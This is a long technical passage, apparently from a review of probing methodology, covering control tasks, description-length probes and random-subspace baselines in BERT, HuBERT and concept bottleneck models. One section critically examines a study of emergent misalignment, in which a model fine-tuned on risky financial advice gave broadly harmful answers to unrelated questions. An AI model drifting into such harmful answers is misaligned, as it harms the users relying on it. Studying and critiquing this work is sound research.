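Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs a control, but object that a control task gives each word a single tag. "Love" always gets the same tag, even though it is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "I love you". The task therefore removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary for tagging.

They also point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure lookup table, which needs no training. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. But memorising is part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words.

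The first objection seems weaker, since a control task can measure word memorisation only if each word keeps its label. The second is harder to answer, because a lookup table already gets about 90% of English tags right, so a probe that remembers words is legitimately doing much of the real task. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised words, which is a reason for caution about its score but not obviously a reason to prefer a different probe.

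The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe made mistakes on names ending in "-s", which led them to suspect that it misrepresents ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so the simpler one must misrepresent ELMo more often. Their conclusion follows if the aim is to find all the information in the states, but not if the aim is to find the information that ELMo encodes in an easily readable form.

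### Ease of extraction

An encrypted message shows why ease of extraction is a legitimate thing to study. Encryption loses no information, but a reader without the key can't use it. *Usable information* puts this in terms of a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the definition as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where each H_V is the lowest average loss that a member of V can reach, without the input X and with it. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, although it can't increase the mutual information. A layer of a network can do the same for parts of speech.

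Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may show whether later parts of a system can easily use the information. They recommend research on ease of extraction, but object that nobody had defined it properly and that the number of layers in a probe is too crude a measure. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly lists carrying information and being exploitable by the model as separate requirements for a representation.

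The control-task side adopted the idea of conditioning on a simpler input in *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which measured the usable information that a state adds to a word's context-free vector. After this adjustment, parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought. Selectivity had also shifted the comparison of ELMo's layers toward deeper layers, but conditional probing uses only real labels.

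### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe learns labels from a model's states without setting a hand-picked limit on the probe. The measure is the fewest bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both have the states but only Alice has the labels. If the labels are easy to learn from the states, a probe soon predicts most of them and Alice has little left to send.

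Their online code sends the labels in blocks. Suppose there are eight words and four possible tags. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to encode, so all eight take 16 bits.

1. Alice sends the first two labels at full price, for 4 bits.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on those two labels. Say the probe gives the correct tags of the third and fourth words a probability of 0.5 each. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so these two cost 1 bit each.
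3. They retrain on all four labels. The probe now gives each of the last four correct tags a probability of 0.9, for about 0.15 bits each or 0.6 bits together.

The total is 6.6 bits. Suppose instead that the tags are random, as in a control task. If the third and fourth words are new, the probe cannot predict their labels, which take the full 4 bits. If two of the last four words have occurred before and two are new, those four labels take about 0.15 + 0.15 + 2 + 2 = 4.3 bits. The total is then 12.3 bits. A probe trained on all eight words might fit both sets of labels perfectly, even though the random labels take almost twice as many bits to send.

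Voita and Titov applied this code to Hewitt and Liang's ELMo data, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| States | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code: real tags | Code: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

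On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. As expected, the random tags took more bits to encode, about 1.7 times as many as the real tags. (The paper rounds this up to twice.) Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe sizes, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten. Code length also varied less between training runs. ELMo1 had higher accuracy than ELMo2 with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, but their code lengths were clearly different.

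A second method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save. On ELMo1 it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones. Training therefore determines the probe's size, which Hewitt and Liang had to choose by hand.

Description length ranks ELMo1 first, but selectivity with the linear probe ranked ELMo2 first, so description length does not settle which layer is better. Anything in a layer that helps with tagging improves its description length, including easy access to the word, but that access lowers its selectivity. Anyone who cites one of the rankings should say whether they want easy access to the word to count in a layer's favour.

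The comparison with random weights also depends on the unit of measurement. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors, replaced everything above them with random matrices, and used another corpus with 48 tags. Encoding the tags took 462 thousand bits with the word vectors, 294 thousand with the random layers and 192 thousand with the trained first layer. They report that the random network gains less than half as much from context as the trained one, which is true if the gain is measured in compression, the ratio of the uncompressed code length to the actual code length. But the random layers saved 168 thousand bits relative to the word vectors and the trained layer saved 270 thousand, so measured in bits, the random network gained 62% as much.

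### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps. They start by rearranging the equation for the probe's loss:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

They argue that a probe's loss can be low because the state contains a lot of information or because the penalty is small. A small penalty means that the probe has learned the task well. They take this to vindicate Hewitt and Liang's distinction. But the penalty can't be negative, so a probe can't reach a low loss on new data unless the state contains the information. The equation does show that when a probe has a lower loss on one layer than on another, the difference may come entirely from the penalty.

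They then compare the controls. If one measures selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, selectivity and gain both have an error of the same form, which is the penalty on the real task minus the penalty on the control, apart from constants. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the state. This is false for Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the word determines its label and can be identified from the state. The argument can be repaired if the state identifies the word completely, because the state then also fixes the random label, and the term that independence would have made constant is still constant.

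The experiments are less convincing. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, and checked whether selectivity and gain ranked them alike. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They call this high agreement because accuracy and loss correlate about as weakly even within one criterion (0.06 to 0.18). It is more natural to conclude that none of these rankings agree much. Belinkov describes the two criteria as almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically, but these experiments give little support to the empirical claim. Zhu and Rudzicz also used random vectors for their control function, so they did not test fastText.

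### What control accuracy depends on

Control accuracy may not measure the probe alone, even though only the probe can have learned the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by comparing trained GPT-2, a small language model, with a copy whose weights were all random. They used two ordinary probes and a prompt probe, which is a trained prefix that makes the frozen model itself predict the tag as its next token. Accuracies are in percent.

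| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on random tags fell for every probe when the network was untrained, so a control score depends not only on the probe but also on how easily it can recognise words in the representation. The two controls give conflicting results for the prompt. It has the lowest selectivity of the three probes on the trained network (19.8 points), which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but on the untrained network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues trust the second comparison. That comparison is not quite fair to the other probes, because a prompt works through the model's own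 layers, which are of little use to it when untrained.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, random tags had been easier to learn from the untrained encoder, probably because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. The probes and their training also differed. A control score from one network therefore can't be reused for another, and has to be measured again on each set of states.

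### Test sets that reward memorising

If a probe on random states does well by memorising words, another remedy is to test it on items where memorising fails. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 widely used datasets for ten tasks and found that most had many items in both the training and test data. They removed the test items that a probe could get right by memorising labels, then compared BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with untrained copies.

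On the Penn Treebank tags, a linear probe reached 83.3% on the items left after filtering when trained on BERT, and 24.8% when trained on the untrained copy. A probe with a hidden layer reached 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on the untrained copy. In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering reduced performance more for the untrained encoders than for the trained ones. The exceptions include a hard pronoun task, where the linear probes stayed near 50% whether or not the encoder was trained, and predicting whether two words have a direct grammatical link.

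The paper concludes from this that small gaps between trained and random encoders come largely from biased test data. However, the filter exaggerates the gap, because it keeps the items that a memoriser gets wrong and discards those it gets right. Any probe that relies on memory must therefore do badly. The gap was also wide before filtering. The percentage drops in the paper imply accuracies of about 97% for BERT and 83% for the untrained copy with the hidden-layer probe, and 97% and 66% with the linear probe. The near-ties that started the debate came from other encoders, some of which had trained word vectors beneath the random layers. Still, BERT's 83% on the filtered items is good evidence that its states offer more than word identity, and this test needs no random labels.

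Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length is necessary. In the classical theory, the penalty for a simple model's complexity depends on its number of parameters and the number of examples, so it is the same for a probe on trained states and one on random states. This holds for linear probes with plenty of data, where comparing description lengths amounts to comparing how well the probes fit. The argument is weaker for the online code with hidden layers, where probes differed greatly in how quickly they learned. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't mean it as a general criticism of the method.

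### Positions since 2025

Recent papers mostly accept that the presence of information is distinct from how easily it can be extracted, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it in a review of the dispute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that decodability comes in degrees, since extracting the same information may take more or less data, or a simpler or more complex decoder. Recent papers differ more in which control they use. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports the online code instead of accuracy, on the grounds that probes can score well with random labels or random networks.

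Control tasks have uses beyond measuring accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measures how strongly a model's prediction error responds to changes within the subspace a probe uses, compared with a random subspace of the same rank, and then subtracts the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. To test whether a model saw a benchmark in training, *Excess Separability* calls for two controls, a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items.

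The advice to use the most powerful probe has held up less well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) objects that an unrestricted probe may succeed through its own power. It allows nonlinear probes, but looks for families of them that stay the same when one rotates, stretches or shifts the states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues including Pimentel, raises a similar problem for a related method, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm, which makes a successful match meaningless. Limiting the maps to linear ones avoids this, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

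## Concept bottleneck models: why random projections decode so well

A random-subspace baseline trains the probe on random directions but keeps the real labels, unlike a control task, which randomises them. Image classifiers with a concept bottleneck help show why such baselines often score so well, because every direction in the bottleneck is named after a concept it is supposed to represent.

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on human-readable concepts, then predicts its class from those scores alone. A model that identifies bird species, for example, might score "yellow belly" and "black crown". If the scores mean what their names suggest, a person can see why the model chose a species. The original design needs concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. A post-hoc concept bottleneck starts from an existing image network instead.

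1. The frozen network turns an image into a state a of d numbers.
2. A matrix with K rows, one for each concept, multiplies a and gives K concept scores.
3. A small classifier, often linear, picks the class from the K scores.

Researchers find the rows either by training probes on another dataset with concept labels or by using a vision-language model to label the images. The K rows span a readout subspace, and the final classifier is a probe on that subspace.

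### Named concepts against random directions

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested how much the named directions contribute to accuracy. They filled a K × d matrix with independent standard normal numbers, scaled each row to length one and froze the matrix. They then trained only the final classifier, a linear layer with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

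The test used four datasets: CUB-200, with photographs of 200 bird species; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with small photographs in 10 and 100 classes; and Elements, with computer-drawn objects in 36 classes that combine a shape, a colour and a texture. The frozen networks were a ResNet-18 for the birds, the image encoder of the vision-language model CLIP for the two CIFAR sets, and a five-layer network for Elements. The concept lists came from sources such as Broden (an image collection with concept labels), ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) and the language model GPT-3. The researchers increased K, the number of random directions, until it was slightly larger than the number of concepts in the longest list.

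On every dataset, accuracy with random directions rose with K and approached the accuracy of the same network without a bottleneck. The learned concept directions did only marginally better than an equal number of random ones. (The paper plots these accuracies against K and doesn't list them, so one has to judge the margin from the curves.)

The paper gives figures for Elements that show why final accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. The researchers knew each object's true shape, colour and texture, so they could check the concept scores directly. They could also replace the trained final classifier with the correct fixed rule, which, for example, maps "red", "striped" and "square" to the class "red striped square". All figures are accuracies in percent, and guessing would pick the right class 2.8% of the time.

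| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Classes, trained classifier | Classes, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, images of a very different kind | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier scored at least 99% in every row, even where the concept scores were nearly useless under their own names. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule barely beat guessing. (Even the 85% concept accuracy in that row is weak, because any one image lacks most of the concepts, so a detector that rarely fires is usually right.)

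The random control therefore shows that final accuracy is not evidence that the concepts match their names. Learned concepts can still match their names, as they did in the first row, but checking this requires testing the concept scores themselves.

### Recovering the state from random readings

A classifier can do well on meaningless scores if those scores determine the state. Suppose a state always has the form (x, y, x + y), so its three numbers vary in only two dimensions. Projecting it onto two arbitrary directions, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6), gives the scores 1.4x + 0.8y and −0.6x + 0.2y. For the state (1, 2, 3), the scores are 3.0 and −0.2. Setting the two formulas equal to these values gives two equations whose only solution is x = 1 and y = 2. Any classification that is possible from the full state is therefore also possible from the two scores.

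Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. If all states lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace with orthonormal basis B, then a = Bz for some vector z of m numbers, and a random matrix R gives the scores c = RBz. As long as K is at least m, one can almost surely solve for the state:

a = B(RB)⁺c,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves such a system of equations. Every step is linear, so a linear classifier on the random scores can copy the original linear classifier exactly.

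Real states lie at best near a curved surface. For that case, the paper uses a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem on how well random projections preserve distances. The number of random directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering a state from a curved surface may take a nonlinear classifier, but the experiment used a linear one. A linear decoder reconstructed the states with steadily smaller error as K grew, which fits the linear explanation reasonably well.

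This argument applies when K is large enough for recovery. Probing studies usually test subspaces of a few dimensions, where most of the state is lost, and random directions often do well there too.

### Two classes with equal noise

Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed states with the same covariance matrix Σ, and let δ be the difference between their means. A linear probe computes wᵀh for some weight vector w. On that reading, the class means are wᵀδ apart and each class has a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). If the probe puts its threshold halfway, its accuracy is Φ(half the distance in standard deviations), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best choice is w = Σ⁻¹δ, which gives

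accuracy = Φ(D/2), with D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

A D of 2 gives 84%, and a D of 4 gives 97.7%.

Now let the noise be equal in all d directions, with variance σ². Then D² is ‖δ‖²/σ². In a random k-dimensional subspace, the noise in each direction is still σ², but only part of δ remains. The squared components of δ along any d perpendicular directions add up to ‖δ‖². Random directions favour none of them, so each has 1/d of the total on average, and k of them together have k/d. On average, therefore,

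D² in the subspace = (k/d) · D².

BERT and the speech model HuBERT have width d = 768. With k = 28 and D = 10, the full space gives practically perfect accuracy, since Φ(5) is 0.9999997. The random subspace keeps 28/768 of D², which is 3.65, and loses the other 96%. D in the subspace is therefore about 1.9, which still gives an accuracy of Φ(0.95), or about 83%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of k. The last column gives the accuracy for draws that keep one standard deviation less or more of D² than average.

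| k | Average D² | Accuracy | Range over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 64% | 58–68% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 72% | 66–75% |
| 28 | 3.6 | 83% | 79–86% |
| 100 | 13.0 | 96% | 95–97% |
| 300 | 39.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Accuracy levels off long before the subspace has captured most of D². At k = 100, accuracy is within four points of perfect, even though the subspace misses 87% of D². For the concept bottlenecks, this means that small accuracy gaps near the ceiling can correspond to large differences in D². For two classes, 96% accuracy corresponds to a D² of about 12, and 99% to about 22. A learned subspace that is "only marginally" more accurate may therefore separate the classes much better, and a harder task or a smaller K would show the difference.

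In this model, a learned subspace needs only one direction, δ, to reach the full accuracy. But the learned concepts did little better than random ones, and one likely reason is that they weren't chosen to tell the classes apart. A direction that detects stripes may be little better than an arbitrary one for distinguishing two bird species.

If states and noise both stay within m dimensions, a random subspace with k below m keeps on average k/m of D², regardless of d. With m = 100 in the example, 28 random directions would keep a D² of 28, enough for 99.6% accuracy. Random directions therefore do better when the states occupy fewer dimensions, which connects this calculation to the recovery argument.

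### Unequal noise and the share of variance

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. For small k, an approximation still works. A random direction mixes all the directions of the space, so the noise along it is close to the average, tr Σ/d, where tr Σ is the sum of the noise variances over all d directions. The squared mean difference still shrinks to (k/d)‖δ‖² on average. Dividing one by the other gives

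D² in the subspace ≈ k‖δ‖²/tr Σ.

The width d cancels out, leaving the size of the concept difference relative to the total noise across all directions of the state. The full-space D² depends on Σ⁻¹, so it is large whenever δ lies in a low-variance direction. A small random subspace can't exploit this, because each of its directions also picks up noise from the high-variance directions of the state.

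The ratio can be expressed as a share of variance. With two equally common classes, the difference between the means adds ‖δ‖²/4 to the total variance. If that is a share s of the total, the approximation becomes 4ks/(1 − s). Suppose we read three concepts from 28 random directions, and a probe on the full space decodes all three equally well, with D = 10 for each.

| Concept's share of the variance | Full space | 28 random directions |
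|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.99% | 57% |
| 3.2% | over 99.99% | 83% |
| 10% | over 99.99% | 96% |

The second row repeats the equal-noise example. The random baseline differs by almost 40 points between equally decodable concepts, so it mainly measures how much of the variance a concept occupies. When a concept occupies little variance, the baseline is low, and any method that finds the concept's direction will easily beat random subspaces.

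The approximation requires the variance to be spread over many more than k directions. Suppose one high-variance direction, perpendicular to δ, doubles the total noise in the equal-noise example. A probe with 28 random readings can combine them to cancel that direction, leaving 27 dimensions, so the true D² is about 3.5 and the accuracy is still about 83%. The formula instead halves D² to 1.8, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

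*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), a paper on hiding prompts from people who can see a model's hidden states, contains a proposition that agrees with both formulas. If a unit vector points in a uniformly random direction, the share of its squared length that lies in a fixed k-dimensional subspace follows a Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2) distribution, with mean k/d. Only the angle between vector and subspace matters, so the same holds for a fixed δ and a random subspace. This confirms the equal-noise formula exactly and gives the spread in the table above. For k = 28 and d = 768, the share averages 3.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

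When the noise differs across directions, the proposition confirms that the squared mean difference averages (k/d)‖δ‖² and the noise variance per direction averages tr Σ/d. Dividing the first by the second is an additional approximation.

Bell also compared the rule with real states from ten language models of 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. For each model, Bell took the subspace of the 128 directions to which the loss was most sensitive and measured how much of the distance between neighbouring prompts it preserved. For distances rather than squared distances, the rule predicts √(k/d), and this prediction explained 93% of the variation across models. By this measure, a subspace chosen for its importance to the model preserved about as much as a random one. Bell treats the fit as an empirical pattern because the theory requires states to be equally spread in all directions, and the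 real states are far from that.

### What matched rank leaves unmatched

Random subspaces of the same rank are thus a fair comparison only for claims about rank. When variance is unequal across directions, a learned subspace can beat them by a wide margin just by containing high-variance directions. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures how much of the difference between a multilingual model's states for the same problem in two languages lies in a given subspace. In a Qwen2.5 model, a learned subspace captured 47.9% of this difference with 10 dimensions and 74.0% with 100, while 100 random dimensions captured 2.8%, which is k/d for a state of about 3,600 numbers.

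The directions in which the states vary most, found without any language labels, also captured a substantial share, so the gap is less decisive than it looks. The learned subspace still captured more at the layers where the study compared the two. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that a high share alone doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language.

The same k/d rule applies to the overlap of two subspaces, measured by the average squared cosine of the angles between them, so comparing overlaps at different ranks can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares subspaces found by repeated training runs of the same method. The overlap was 0.683 in GPT-2 and 0.274 in Pythia-6.9B. The GPT-2 subspaces had about 455 of 768 possible dimensions, and random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.592. The Pythia subspaces were much smaller, and the random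 baseline for them was 0.029. Pythia's overlap was therefore about 9 times the level expected by chance, compared with about 1.2 times for GPT-2.

When the rank is low, random subspaces overlap so little that almost any structure produces a larger overlap. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted four-dimensional "persona" subspaces from a language model with 5,120-dimensional states. The model read the same answer twice, with one prompt describing the answer's author as reckless and the other as cautious, and the directions in which the states differed most formed the subspace. Subspaces from four topics (medicine, finance, sport and code) overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the random value of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way as a control, overlapped by 0.801, over 1,000 times the random value.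 Even the persona and style subspaces, which Nadaf counts as distinct, overlapped by more than 100 times the random value. A large multiple of the random value therefore means very little here, and the comparison with style is much more informative.

### A random control that removed almost nothing

Nadaf's main experiment used a random subspace as a control for an intervention. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting a persona subspace of at most four dimensions out of the states at each of three layers. Each condition had 2,100 answers, pooled over three training runs.

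| Subspace removed during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 27.5% |

The control matched the number of dimensions, the layers and the operation, but not how much of the state each projection removed. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry on average 0.08% of a state's squared length, and Nadaf notes that the persona subspace carried a much larger share. A threshold set before the experiment gives a rough lower bound on the persona subspace's share. For at least one persona direction at one layer, the typical component had to reach 5% of the state's length, or 0.25% of its squared length, which is about three times the share of the whole random subspace.

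The result may therefore be specific to the persona subspace, or removing any four directions that the model uses heavily may prevent misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges that a random control matched for usage would distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one. Nadaf did narrow the possibilities by leaving in place the direction associated with the model's usual assistant behaviour, which partly overlapped with the persona subspace. The misalignment rate stayed at zero.

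The experiment also used only one random subspace. The three training runs repeated the fine-tuning with the same random directions, so they don't show how the results would differ with other random subspaces. I expect this matters less than the difference in size, since practically every random four-dimensional subspace would remove less than 0.3% of the squared length.

Nadaf's second intervention had a better-matched control. Adding the leading persona direction to the original model's states, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to 45.4% as the dose increased. A random vector of the same length caused none over that range of doses, so the size of the change alone can't explain the difference. Another direction in which the model's states vary strongly might still have had a similar effect.

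Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which was to give reckless financial advice. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the model lost a tendency to misalignment or the ability to play such a character at all, and a random-subspace control couldn't resolve this.

Ignoring variance can also make related subspaces look unrelated. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared the subspace from which a probe reads the correct answer with the one from which a probe reads the model's own answer. In later layers the two were nearly perpendicular, close to the 88.7° average for random subspaces. A second measure compared how the states are arranged after projection onto each subspace. By this measure, the similarity was 0.4 to 0.8, while random subspaces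 reached at most about 0.2. Angles count all directions equally, but the states vary more along some directions than others, so readings from perpendicular subspaces can still be strongly correlated.

### How to draw random subspaces

A uniform random subspace is one for which every orientation is equally likely. The standard recipe has two steps.

1. Fill a matrix G with d rows and k columns with independent standard normal numbers.
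2. Make the columns perpendicular and of length one, usually by a QR decomposition. The resulting matrix U is an orthonormal basis, and Uᵀh gives the k readings of a state h.

For example, let the two columns of G be (1, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 3). The first has length 3, so u₁ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The second has a component of 3 along u₁, and subtracting 3u₁ leaves (2, −2, 1). This vector also has length 3, so u₂ = (2/3, −2/3, 1/3).

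Drawing a vector's entries independently from a standard normal distribution makes every direction equally likely, because the joint density depends only on the vector's length. Drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1 would favour directions towards the corners of a cube. Picking k neurons at random doesn't sample directions uniformly either, and single neurons may behave differently from mixtures of neurons.

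Schmalwasser and colleagues scaled their random rows to length one but did not make them perpendicular. Making them perpendicular would not have changed the subspace, so an unrestricted linear classifier would do equally well either way. However, their classifier penalised large weights and having many of them, so the choice of basis could have had a small effect.

One random draw is rarely enough for a probing baseline. In the equal-noise example, 28 random directions give 79% to 86% within one standard deviation, so a learned subspace at 85% could clearly beat one draw and lose to the next. The relative spread of D² is roughly √(2/k), which is about 26% for 28 directions and about 80% for three, the number used for the baseline in the emotion experiment discussed below. Every draw should use the same data split as the learned subspace. If the researchers picked the best layer for the learned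 subspace, they should do the same for every random one.

If a learned subspace beats all N randomly drawn subspaces, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(N + 1). Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, averaged five draws when comparing subspaces of a network's weights, and *Beyond Language* (2026) used ten draws of ten dimensions in language models. Five or ten draws give a decent estimate of the average, but beating all ten gives a p-value no lower than 0.09, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 draws.

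Drawing the directions from the data's own covariance can correct a mismatch in variance, which more draws can't do. Elsayed and colleagues used this practice from neuroscience in 2016 on recordings from the motor cortex. It only requires multiplying G by the square root of the covariance matrix before making its columns perpendicular. Each column then behaves like a random state with the data's covariance, so high-variance directions are favored. Suppose eight of 768 directions share half of the variance equally and the other 760 share the rest. A uniformly random direction carries 0.13% of the variance on average, and one drawn from the covariance carries about 3%. Jiang's variance-matched random directions correct the mismatch more exactly.

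This control is stricter and can be too strict. The covariance of all the states includes the difference between the classes, so the random directions are biased towards the concept under test. In the equal-noise example, the concept makes up 3.2% of the variance. Drawing 28 directions from the total covariance would capture about half of D² instead of 3.6%, and the baseline would rise from 83% to over 99.9%. Even a learned subspace consisting of exactly the right direction could not visibly beat that. Estimating the covariance within each class avoids the problem and, in this example, brings the baseline back to 83%.

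## Gender, professions, phones and speakers: learned and random subspaces in BERT and HuBERT

The calculations for random projections imply that random directions should decode some concepts well and others hardly at all, even when the full space decodes both. Naowarat and colleagues compared random subspaces with learned ones for gender and profession in BERT, and for phones (the individual sounds of speech) and speaker identity in HuBERT. Their results vary about as widely as the calculations imply. Depending on the concept and the model, random directions recovered between 4% and 100% of the full space's improvement over the majority-class rate.

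### Four measures on three sets of data

The BERT data are short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turns each biography into a single state. The subspaces are found on the training set, and the probes are trained on projected states from the development set and scored on the test set. Earlier studies of concept removal often used the same data to find the subspaces and train the probes, which can make a removal look complete when it isn't.

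Retention and complement accuracy measure how well a subspace contains its own concept. Purity and interference measure its overlap with another concept. Purity is the probe's error rate on the other concept when it uses only the subspace, and interference is the error rate on that concept after the subspace is removed. A profession subspace unrelated to gender would have high purity and low interference.

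A probe on BERT's full space predicts gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. One of the learned profession subspaces had a purity of 26.6 and an interference of 15.1. This means that a probe could still predict gender with 73.4% accuracy inside the subspace, and that removing the subspace lowered gender accuracy from 99.1% to 84.9%.

### Five ways of finding a subspace

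The study compared five methods, which all use labels.

- Logistic regression takes the weight rows of an ordinary linear probe.
- Linear discriminant analysis takes the directions along which the classes lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.
- The centroid method takes the span of the class averages.
- The covariance method takes the directions in which the state covaries with the labels, which are the directions from the overall average to each class average.
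- LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 for erasing concepts, also uses these covariances, but first rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. It finds the subspace in the rescaled states and then undoes the rescaling.

The rescaling matters because the best direction for reading a concept usually differs from the direction in which the concept shifts the states. Suppose a state has two numbers, (y + n, n), where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and n is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first number.

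| Method | Reads | Accuracy | Leaves behind | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | y + n | 97.7% | n | 50% |
| Discriminant analysis | y | 100% | y + 2n | 84.1% |
| LEACE | y | 100% | n | 50% |

Discriminant analysis subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and gives y exactly. But deleting that direction lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount. The state (1.3, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0.8), which still depends on y. LEACE computes y the same way but subtracts it only from the first number, leaving (0.3, 0.3). LEACE's projection is oblique, while the other methods use orthogonal projections.

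More generally, with an unrestricted linear probe, LEACE should have the same retention and purity as discriminant analysis, and the same complement accuracy and interference as the covariance method. In pre-trained BERT and in HuBERT, each pair of scores agrees to within 0.3 points. Naowarat and colleagues found LEACE the best method overall, probably entirely because it combines the better way of reading with the better way of deleting.

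### What random directions retain

Each baseline subspace uses one random direction per class, and the random scores below are averages over five such subspaces. All figures are accuracies in percent, and "best learned" is the highest retention among the five methods.

| Model and concept | Majority class | Random subspaces | Best learned | Full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 53.5 | 60.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
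| BERT, profession | 30.0 | 53.4 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, gender | 53.5 | 55.3 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, profession | 30.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| HuBERT, phones | 7.8 | 57.9 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| HuBERT, speakers | 2.7 | 7.5 | 48.9 | 79.9 |

For professions in pre-trained BERT, random subspaces recover about half of the full space's gain over the majority-class rate, so only the 24-point gap between random directions and logistic regression is evidence for a particular subspace. The learned subspace also beats the full space by 3 points, although it can't contain more information. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to probes with fewer inputs generalising better to the test set. The subspace also draws on labels from the training set, which the probe on the full space never saw.

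In BERT fine-tuned to classify professions, the random subspaces did as well as the full space. Since practically any 28 directions would have worked, the 84.7% for logistic regression is not strong evidence of a compact profession subspace, even though it is far above the majority-class rate of 30%. The random subspaces probably did so well because fine-tuning pushed the professions apart until the differences between them made up much of the variance.

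Gender, by contrast, became harder to decode after fine-tuning. A probe on 28 random directions decoded it with 95.4% accuracy before fine-tuning and 81.8% after, while accuracy on the full space fell only from 99.1% to 96.1%. Someone using only a full-space probe would have mostly missed this change. Naowarat and colleagues take it as a sign that fine-tuning suppressed gender information.

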